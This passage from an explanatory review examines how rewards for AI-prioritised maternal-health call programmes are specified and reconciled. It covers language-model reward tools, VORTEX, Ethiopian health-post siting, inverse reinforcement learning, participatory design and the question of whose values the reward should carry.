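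The proof also requires positive scores, but a candidate that does worse than the default has a negative score. Multiplying two negative scores gives a positive product, so a harmful candidate can rank above a helpful one. For example, a candidate that scores −0.2 on both clauses has a product of 0.04, while one that scores 0.1 on both has a product of 0.01. A programme using the product should first discard every candidate with a negative score, or measure outcomes from a lower starting point.

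### What the simulations found

Verma and colleagues tested the system on simulated populations of 2,100 people, with 210 contacts a week for 12 weeks. They wrote 12 instructions, each prioritising two groups: people with a high or low value of one feature (age, income or education) and people with a high or low value of another. They ran every instruction on 15 instances based on ARMMAN's data and compared the two favoured groups' engagement with their engagement under the default reward.

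| Method | Combined change for the two groups | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked once, no simulation | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Social Choice Language Model, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Social Choice Language Model, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Social Choice Language Model, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% |

Choosing the reward separately made a clear difference. On average, the Decision-Language Model left one of the two favoured groups worse off than if nobody had asked for priority. The scoring method in which the language model rates the candidates had the same problem. When it used the sum of the scores, it gained 8.7% in total but left the worse-served group 6.5% below the default.

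Maximising the minimum gave up almost half of the combined gain without doing more for the group it was meant to protect. This may be because the evaluation defined the groups differently from the scorer. The evaluation counted only the lowest or highest bracket of a feature as "low" or "high", and some of these brackets are tiny. In one printed simulation, women aged 51 to 60 accounted for about 1% of all engagement, as did women in the highest income bracket. A few calls can produce a large percentage change in such a small group.

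The results were much worse when Verma and colleagues used broader groups, counting the three lowest or highest brackets. Every method then reduced the combined engagement of the groups it was supposed to favour, by amounts ranging from 0.4% when maximising the minimum to 10.5% for one of the versions scored by the language model. The three lowest income brackets include most of the women, so this partly reflects the fall in total engagement. But a health worker who says "low income" could easily mean more than the lowest bracket, in which case the instruction might have reduced engagement among the women it was meant to help.

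To test for side effects, Verma and colleagues used 18 instructions, the original 12 plus six with only one priority each. They tested each method with the instruction alone and with added requests to avoid shifts in other features or to protect total engagement. The Social Choice Language Model maximised the sum in these tests.

| Method | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift | Change in total engagement |
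|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model, instruction only | 6.8% | 0.302 | −6.2% |
| Decision-Language Model, also asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 | – |
| Social Choice Language Model, instruction only | 13.1% | 0.316 | −5.4% |
| Social Choice Language Model, with clauses against shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 | – |
| Decision-Language Model, also asked to protect the total | 3.4% | – | −5.7% |
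| Social Choice Language Model, with a clause for the total | 8.9% | – | −3.9% |
| Social Choice Language Model, with both kinds of clause | 11.5% | – | −3.9% |

Prompting the language model to avoid shifts barely reduced them and eliminated the gain for the favoured groups. Scoring the shifts separately cut them by more than two-thirds.

The favoured groups also gained more, 15.4% instead of 13.1%, which is surprising because an extra aim should normally reduce their gain. The difference could be chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. It could also arise because the groups are defined narrowly. A reward that favours only the lowest income bracket affects few women, so it has little effect on other features, and it scores well in an evaluation that measures only that bracket.

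The clauses protect only the overall distribution of features that the programme records. Total engagement among highly educated women could stay the same while older women in that group lost calls to younger ones. If the programme doesn't record who shares a phone, no clause can protect women who do.

### Invented call effects and a scorer that shares the model's mistakes

Verma and colleagues took the women's behaviour without calls from ARMMAN's records but invented the effects of calls. In their formula, a call helps a woman more if she is older, poorer or better educated. The instruction to prioritise low-income and older beneficiaries is therefore easy to satisfy. An instruction to favour young women with little schooling would be harder to satisfy.

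The invented effects are also extreme in two of the three datasets. In those two, the formula multiplies age or education by 10 and adds the result to a probability. The scale runs from 0 to 1 in the synthetic version, so a woman in the middle would gain about 5, although a probability cannot exceed 1. If the simulation caps the result, a call almost always works for such women. The comparison between methods may still hold, but the percentages are not forecasts for a real programme.

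Another weakness is that the same kind of language model writes both the candidates and the rewards used to score them. In one printed example, the instruction is to focus on young mothers, but Gemini's formula rewards women who left school between the sixth and ninth grades. This formula would probably score badly and do no harm as a candidate, but if it were used to score a clause, it would make the adjudicator favour the wrong women, whichever welfare function the user had chosen. A person should therefore check the clause rewards, which are short and usually concern a single feature.

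### VORTEX: adding to the existing objective

Xiong and Tambe's system, VORTEX, keeps the programme's existing objective as the default reward, and a language model only adds small bonuses to it.

They treat this as a problem with two objectives. One is U, the total default reward. The other is to reduce C, the gap between the mix of women whom staff phone and the mix that the user wants. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the combined aim is to maximise

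$$\lambda U(\pi)-(1-\lambda)\,C(\pi).$$

Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal combination of the two, but only under strong assumptions. The planner must find the best policy for every reward, which is impractical for all but tiny programmes. The language model's interpretation of the preference must correspond to some fixed λ, and its feedback must point on average towards a better combined result. The stated assumption allows limited bias in the feedback, but the proof treats the feedback's errors as averaging to zero. The published run in which the feedback kept recommending a larger bonus after the favoured group had passed its target is evidence that they do not.

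The proof also assumes that the two-objective problem is convex, which roughly means that compromises between any two policies are at least as good as their average. Without convexity, a weighted sum may never select a balanced option, as in the earlier example with two groups and two calls. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) gives a case with three Pareto-optimal options, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the weights sum to 1, the third option always scores 0.4, while at least one of the first two scores 0.5 or more.

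Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would not establish which Pareto-optimal point VORTEX reaches or how much total engagement is lost. In one simulation, half of the mothers had low incomes, and the default policy gave them 22% of the calls. With an instruction to prefer low-income mothers slightly, their share rose to 75%. That is a large correction for a slight preference, and the shares don't measure who benefited from the calls.

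Keeping the bonuses small is a more practical safeguard. If the planner finds the best policy with the bonuses included, the default reward cannot fall by more than the bonus points rise. In the published run that favoured older mothers, a call to an older mother earned 0.02 points and a call to a younger one lost 0.01. Moving all 400 calls from younger to older mothers would add 12 bonus points a round, so the limit on the loss was about 3% of the default policy's reward of roughly 430. The default reward actually fell by 0.7%.

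### Health posts in Ethiopia: a floor under the total

Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading some rural health posts and can afford only a few each year. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* describes a system for choosing sites that balances expert advice against the number of people within a two-hour walk. Unlike VORTEX, the system guarantees a minimum for its measurable objective, which here is the number of people within that distance.

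Without advice, a greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the site that adds the most people to those already covered. It always covers at least 63% as many people as the best possible set of sites. This guarantee requires that a new facility never reduce coverage and that it add less when more facilities already exist, as happens when facilities serve some of the same people.

A language model reads the experts' comments and proposes how many facilities each district should get. The algorithm then chooses exact sites, with two settings between 0 and 1 that limit the language model's influence. The setting φ is the share of picks that the algorithm protects. For these protected picks, the algorithm accepts a site in the planned districts only if it adds at least a fraction β of the coverage that the best site anywhere would add. In the paper's example, β is 0.5, the best site anywhere would add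 10 units of coverage, and the best site in the planned districts would add 4. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the algorithm overrides the plan. After making its protected picks, it follows the plan however much coverage this loses.

The final choice covers at least a fraction $1-e^{-\varphi\beta}$ of the best possible coverage. With β = 1, protecting every pick guarantees 63%, protecting half guarantees 39%, and protecting none (φ = 0) guarantees nothing. The bound does not guarantee that the choice follows the advice, which the language model may misread. The paper reports that its comparison of two kinds of feedback satisfied the bound in all three regions. However, φ was 0 in that comparison, so the bound was zero and any choice of sites would have satisfied it.

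In those experiments, coverage fell as agreement with the advice rose. This may be justified if experts know something the population map leaves out, such as which districts have the worst health. But the four advisers were invented, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both their 20 sentences of deliberately conflicting advice and the function that scored agreement with it. The study shows that the system can follow a language model's advice as scored by the same model, but not whether Ethiopian planners would agree that it had followed theirs. It also adds up agreement with the contradictory comments into a single score, so readers can't tell which adviser's advice the system followed most.

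The guarantee concerns facilities that stay in place, so it does not apply to service calls. But a phone programme could use the same idea and fill 70% of each week's list by default Whittle index, highest first, and the rest by the stated priority. As long as no index is negative, the first part alone would keep at least 70% of the default list's total index value. This minimum would be approximate, because the indices depend on estimated call effects, but staff could explain it to anyone who asked why the list had changed.

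## Whose values should the reward carry, and how can they be found out?

All these ways of reconciling priorities require someone to state the priorities first. In the systems described so far, that person is usually a programme manager or a researcher. But the reward also affects the women who receive the calls, the staff who make them, and the people who fund or oversee the programme.

### What each party may want

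*Public Health Calls for/with AI* (Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023) describes six weeks of fieldwork in a call programme that used a restless bandit. The paper disguises the organisations' names, but its authors include staff of ARMMAN and Google, and the programme matches mMitra. The paper appears to draw on the same 24 interviews and two focus groups as the SAHELI team's 2022 paper, plus about 90 hours of observation.

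The callers shared the programme's aim of bringing back women who listened little, but those women often did not pick up, and a run of unanswered calls discouraged staff. As a compromise, the system left out women who had never answered a call.

Some families wanted the messages to stop. One husband, a driver, asked ARMMAN to end them because the repeated calls disturbed him at work. Other messages went to women who had miscarried or lost a child. One hospital supervisor reached a man whose wife had died in childbirth and who was still getting messages about her pregnancy. Staff valued being able to listen to him and stop the messages, but the default reward assigns no value to such a call.

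| Party | What it may want | How the default reward treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Useful advice, help with a problem, or no more calls | Counts only listening |
| Health workers | Calls that people answer, and time to help those who do | Gives no points for an answered call |
| The organisation | More listening, especially among women with the fewest resources | Counts listening equally for everyone |
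| Government | Services that reach every district | Ignores where women live |
| Funders | Results they can count and compare | Supplies a count of engaged weeks |
| Researchers | An objective they can measure and optimise | Suits them well |

The rows for funders and researchers are inferences from their roles. One person can also want several of these things. For example, a caller may care most about the poorest women and still dread a list of phone numbers that nobody answers.

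### Who set SAHELI's reward

According to Ismail and colleagues, ARMMAN chose the definition of engagement. The developers worked with it on the measures of engagement and on how often staff could phone the same woman. Verma and colleagues, in their account of the five-year project, also attribute the definition to ARMMAN. They do not say who decided that every woman's week should count the same, and do not describe asking beneficiaries about it.

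Ismail and colleagues chose not to interview beneficiaries because the women dealt only with human callers, never with the AI system. That choice concerned only their own study, so it does not show whether ARMMAN had asked women what the programme should value. The SAHELI team asked 306 women about the service calls they had received, but knowing whether a call was useful does not settle whose listening should count most.

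Even when everyone shares a value, the reward may not reflect it if the data are inaccurate or missing. The programme used income and education as signs of disadvantage, but most hospital supervisors did not ask about income. They estimated it from the husband's occupation, or from their own impression of the family and its phone. A reward that favours "low income" women therefore partly favours women who looked poor to a supervisor. ARMMAN later replaced income with the husband's occupation on the registration form. It does not record caste or religion, because staff feared misuse of the data and women might have to answer within earshot of others. The reward therefore cannot directly favour women on those grounds, even if everyone agreed that it should.

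### Asking people for weights

The most direct method is to ask people for the numbers. In *multi-criteria decision analysis*, a group agrees on a list of criteria, scores each option on every criterion, gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores. This makes trade-offs explicit, but people often choose weights by how important a criterion sounds, without considering how the weight will affect the result.

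Jain and colleagues show that a reward meant to direct more calls to high-risk women can leave many of them with none. They used records of 2,127 women in Mumbai who shared 71 calls a week. ARMMAN gives each woman one risk point for little schooling, one for low income and one for not owning her phone, and it wanted more calls to go to high-risk women, those with two or three points. The researchers tried a reward of 0.3 for each low-risk woman, whether or not she was engaged, and kept the default for high-risk women, which was 1 if engaged and 0 if not. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women then had no chance of ever getting a call.

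The index formula suggests why. The reward for a low-risk woman is the same in both states, so her index is zero. Nothing has changed among the high-risk women, so the calls go to those who are easiest to bring back. The reward favoured high-risk women as a group but did not specify how to share calls among them.

### Asking people to choose between outcomes

Many people find it easier to choose between two results than to name a weight. Suppose a health worker compares two possible years. In the first, low-income women have 100 engaged weeks and other women have 200. In the second, they have 140 and 120. If she prefers the second, she values 40 more weeks for low-income women above 80 weeks for the others, so she values each low-income woman's week more than twice as much as another woman's. If she would not give up 60 of the others' weeks for 20 more among low-income women, she values it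 less than three times as much, which puts her weight for low-income women between 2 and 3.

Real answers are less consistent, so most methods treat them as noisy. If $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ list the features of two outcomes and w is the list of weights, a common model is

$$P(\text{prefers outcome 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(\Phi_1-\Phi_2)}}.$$

The method then finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In this model, a choice between nearly equal outcomes is close to random, and a large difference makes the choice almost certain.

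Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this approach without running any policy first. A language model proposes the features, and the system generates outcomes by drawing a value for each feature from a plausible range. From many pairs of these outcomes, it picks the one on which the remaining candidate weights disagree most and requests a preference. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. In simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving, the resulting rewards matched the intended ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. But formulas or a language model supplied all the preferences, so the study does not show how well the method works with people.

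People's answers depend on how the question is put. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares judgements about dividing a set of goods among four people. People accepted their own share 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when asked whether to keep it or swap with somebody else. These answers are compatible, since a share can be acceptable without being the best on offer. But a programme would get a very different reward depending on which answer it treated as people's view of fairness.

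### Inferring a reward from past calls

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from decisions instead of statements. It looks for the reward under which an expert's past choices would have been most likely. Jain and colleagues were the first to apply it to restless bandits, with a method called WHIRL. If τ stands for one recorded history and $\pi_R$ for a smoothed version of the index policy under reward R, the method looks for

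$$\max_R\ \sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\sum_i \log P\big(a_{i,t}^{\tau}\mid s_t^{\tau},\pi_R\big).$$

The method computes the indices from a first guess at the rewards, checks how probable the example calls would be under those indices, adjusts every woman's reward slightly to make the calls more probable, and repeats. Older methods have to consider all the women's states jointly and became unusable beyond six people.

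No expert can choose calls for thousands of women every week, so Jain and colleagues made their examples from old records. A service-call manager looks at which groups received calls over the past ten weeks and gives an instruction, such as moving calls from women with a risk score of 0 or 1 to women with a score of 2 or 3. The computer then edits the records, reassigning calls from the first group to randomly chosen women in the second. WHIRL learns from these edited records.

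Under the learned rewards, only 7 high-risk women had no chance of a call, compared with 388 under the hand-set reward. Much of that improvement probably comes from the random choice, which spreads the calls evenly, because the manager's instruction does not mention evenness. Jain and colleagues wanted an even spread, so this is not an error, but the method recovered a value that the designers had put into the examples. The comparison also used only one hand-set reward, which had two levels, whereas WHIRL can set a different reward for every woman.

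Learning from records can also preserve old constraints. The records came from a bandit using the default reward, so any pattern that the manager does not mention stays in the examples. The risk would be greater in a programme where experts did choose the calls. If no caller spoke Gujarati, Gujarati speakers would have received few calls, and the learned reward could give them less weight, as if the experts had cared less about them.

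The index multiplies a woman's weight by the estimated effect of a call, so an error in that estimate can also be mistaken for a value. Suppose an expert phones two women equally often because both respond equally well, but the model underestimates one woman's response by two-thirds. To explain the expert's choices, the method would have to give that woman about three times the other's weight.

In simulation, moving up to 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk women gave the high-risk group 18% more calls and 0.3% more listening. Moving calls to the women the model predicted would respond most gave those women 260% more calls and 11% more listening. A manager might still prefer the first change, but would need both figures to judge how much listening it would forgo.

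Another test recorded whether each woman had listened in each of three weeks, which gives eight possible states. The manager asked for calls to go to women who had missed the last two weeks or more, or had listened only in the middle week. Under the learned policy, more calls also went to women who had listened for two weeks and then missed one, although the instruction was to move calls away from them. Jain and colleagues suggest that the method had learned to act before those women missed a second week. That may be sensible, but the manager did not choose it. The manager sees a simulation of each reward's results and can reject the reward before it takes effect. Jain and colleagues say the system needs more testing, with managers in different Indian states, before a programme uses it.

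### Designing the rule together

In *participatory design*, the people a system affects help to build it. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food further could reach poorer areas, but volunteers would have to drive longer.

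The researchers first asked people which facts should matter in choosing a recipient, such as the distance, the local poverty rate and the time since an organisation's last donation. Donors, volunteers, charity staff and recipient organisations then built models of their own views by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave each fact. Participants could also set the weights directly. Those who did saw which recipient each model would choose in example cases and kept the model that represented them better.

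For every donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the *Borda rule*. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another b, c, a, then b wins with three points, against two for a and one for c. On past donations, the combined rule shared food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without longer journeys. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's past decisions.

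This went much further than a survey, but it left out the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients seldom know where the food comes from, and that the charity did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Ismail and colleagues similarly explain that they did not interview mothers because the mothers never dealt with the AI system. The people these systems are meant to help mostly don't see them, so they will usually have no say if that is a reason not to consult them.

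The study began with 23 participants, all but one of them white, and 15 finished all the individual sessions. People who can attend several meetings over a year differ from those who can't, and a mother with a new baby and a shared phone is unlikely to manage it. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can wear people out, so asking more often is not a complete answer either.

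### Asking a language model instead

Language interfaces such as the Decision-Language Model take much less of people's time, but their main problem is that a short description can fit many different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that longer descriptions do not reliably help. They gave Gemini 3 an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, and the formula it wrote was often no closer to that reward than one it wrote with no description.

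Some studies have used language models in place of the people who would be consulted. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences for training a small model that writes rewards, and invented advisers took the place of Ethiopian planners. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' system, one language model can play the stakeholder while another interviews it. This costs little and is reasonable for testing software, but whether the answers resemble people's has to be tested.

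Han and colleagues tested language models on the same questions that 150 people had answered. Each question described ten items divided among four people, and the respondent in effect judged whether to accept one person's share. Between 55% and 67% of the models' answers matched those of the people they were paired with, while tossing a coin would match about half. No model could have matched everyone, because people disagreed, but the models did best where people already agreed.

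The models also differed from people in consistent ways. They were stricter, accepting shares that left them nothing to envy but rejecting many imperfect ones that people accepted. Most never made a swap that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, whereas a substantial proportion of people did. More capable models did not always match people better. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, matched people 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Training Phi-4 on people's answers mostly taught it to repeat the most common answer, which would hide the disagreement that a consultation should find.

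Most of the people in the audit lived in the United States or Canada. They judged their own share instead of acting as planners, and nobody in the scenarios was sicker or poorer than anyone else. The audit therefore does not measure how well a model would predict an Indian health worker's view of who needs a call. But it gives a programme no reason to assume that a model's answers represent the views of people the programme has not asked.

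### When two health workers disagree

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem better interfaces can solve. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, think much of it is a problem of translation. Health workers and other experts know things the objective leaves out, and priorities change faster than programmers can revise the code. One of their examples is a patrol-scheduling system at Los Angeles airport, first used in 2007. Security agencies' needs shifted with events such as the Olympics, and encoding each change was slow and error-prone. They propose using a language model to turn spoken or written guidance into rewards and constraints, test them in simulation, and offer the user a few solutions based on different interpretations of the guidance.

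Zhao, who also co-wrote the Decision-Language Model paper, accepts that language can make rewards easier to specify but argues that this "does not remove the normative choice". Someone still has to decide whose outcomes count and by how much, and a fluent translation can make a disagreement harder to see.

Two invented health workers, Rekha and Anjali, can make one call between them, to either A or B from the earlier examples. When neither is engaged, A's default index is 0.973 and B's is 0.325. B is poorer and harder to reach. Rekha wants the call to produce as much listening as possible. Anjali thinks an engaged week for B is worth four times as much as one for A, which would raise B's index to 1.30.

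Even an interface that translated both views perfectly would produce two different lists. The programme could average the two weights, but the average is 2.5, and B needs a weight of almost 3 to come first, so A would get the call. If Anjali had asked for a weight of 6, the average would be 3.5 and B would get the call. Averaging therefore lets people gain by exaggerating. Other rules for combining views have their own effects, and the interface cannot determine which rule Rekha and Anjali ought to accept.

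The interface would help if Anjali and Rekha disagreed about facts. Suppose Anjali knows that B's husband has the phone during the day, and that an evening call would give B a 55% chance of listening again instead of 20%. With that information, B's index is 1.08 even at equal weights, so Rekha would choose B too. Health workers know many things like this, and Kong and colleagues are right that formal models often miss them. Such information belongs in the transition probabilities. If the interface turned Anjali's remark into a larger reward for B, it would record a fact as a value.

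Zhao's argument holds for the disagreement that remains once the facts are settled. An easier interface can even make matters worse if only one of the two women has access to it, because the contact list then reflects her values sooner. Kong and colleagues' last step, in which the user chooses among several solutions, would reveal the disagreement only if both women took part.

Translation is also less reliable than their argument requires. One of their sample rewards gives a point for an engaged week and adds three points if the woman is in one of the two lowest education groups. As written, she gets the three points whether or not she is engaged, so the bonus does not change her index and staff would phone exactly the same women. A health worker reading the formula would probably think it did what she had asked.

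### Keeping the choice open to challenge

Several proposed practices would make such problems easier to find. Zhao, for example, wants studies to include an analysis of reward sensitivity among their main results. For Rekha and Anjali, this analysis would show that the list changes only if B's weight passes about 3. If Anjali wanted a weight of 2, they would still disagree in principle, but they wouldn't need to settle the question because the list would be the same. Zhao argues that if a small change in a weight redirects many calls, the study has found a problem with the specification rather than a best policy.

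Zhao also advises against expressing absolute rules as large penalties, because other gains can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a programme must not phone women who have asked for no more calls, and it enforces this by deducting one point for each such call. If A is one of these women, her index falls from 0.973 to −0.027, which seems to work. Months later, someone triples the weight for A's age group. Her index rises to 1.92, and she may be at the top of the list. If the programme instead removes her from the list before ranking, she won't be called, whatever the weights are.

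Each term in the reward should also be traceable to something a person said. For example, a record might show that a named group of health workers asked for priority for poor women, that the programme responded with a weight of 3 for the lowest income bracket, and that supervisors often guess income. Readers could then see that the weight depends on unreliable data. A term that nobody asked for, such as the bonus for little schooling that a language model added in an earlier example, would stand out. Tracing the reward in this way is harder with WHIRL, which produces thousands of individual numbers instead of a formula.

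Jain and colleagues' design already shows the effects on each group before adoption. They rely on this preview to catch a mistaken instruction, but the manager who gave the instruction is the one who checks it. Health workers and some beneficiaries could also review the preview. Where people disagree about how to combine the outcomes, Zhao suggests reporting them separately rather than as one weighted total.

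None of these practices helps a woman who never wanted the calls. To leave mMitra, she had to ring a number and then confirm when staff phoned back. ARMMAN sent monthly reminders by text, but Ismail and colleagues report that many women may not have been able to use the service. Staff were reluctant to remove women who had stopped listening, since some of these women wanted the messages but lacked a phone. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. The default reward counts abstaining as a lapse to correct, so a woman who stops listening because she objects to the messages becomes a higher priority for a call urging her to listen. A simple way to refuse, such as pressing a key during a message, would let the programme distinguish women who object from those who stopped listening for other reasons.

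A woman who wants a call but does not get one can ring ARMMAN and ask, but only if she knows about the service and has a phone to hand. A fuller appeals process would let health workers add someone to the week's list and record why. If many of the additions came from one group, the programme would have evidence that its reward or its predictions were failing that group.

Appeals, however, come after a decision. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, a study of Detroit's food sovereignty movement, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue that the governance of new technology is often top-down and reactive, which leaves marginalised communities little power until harm has happened. For a call programme, acting earlier would mean asking some of the women what they want from it before anyone sets the reward. ARMMAN already phones thousands of them, so it could add a question or two to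 those calls.
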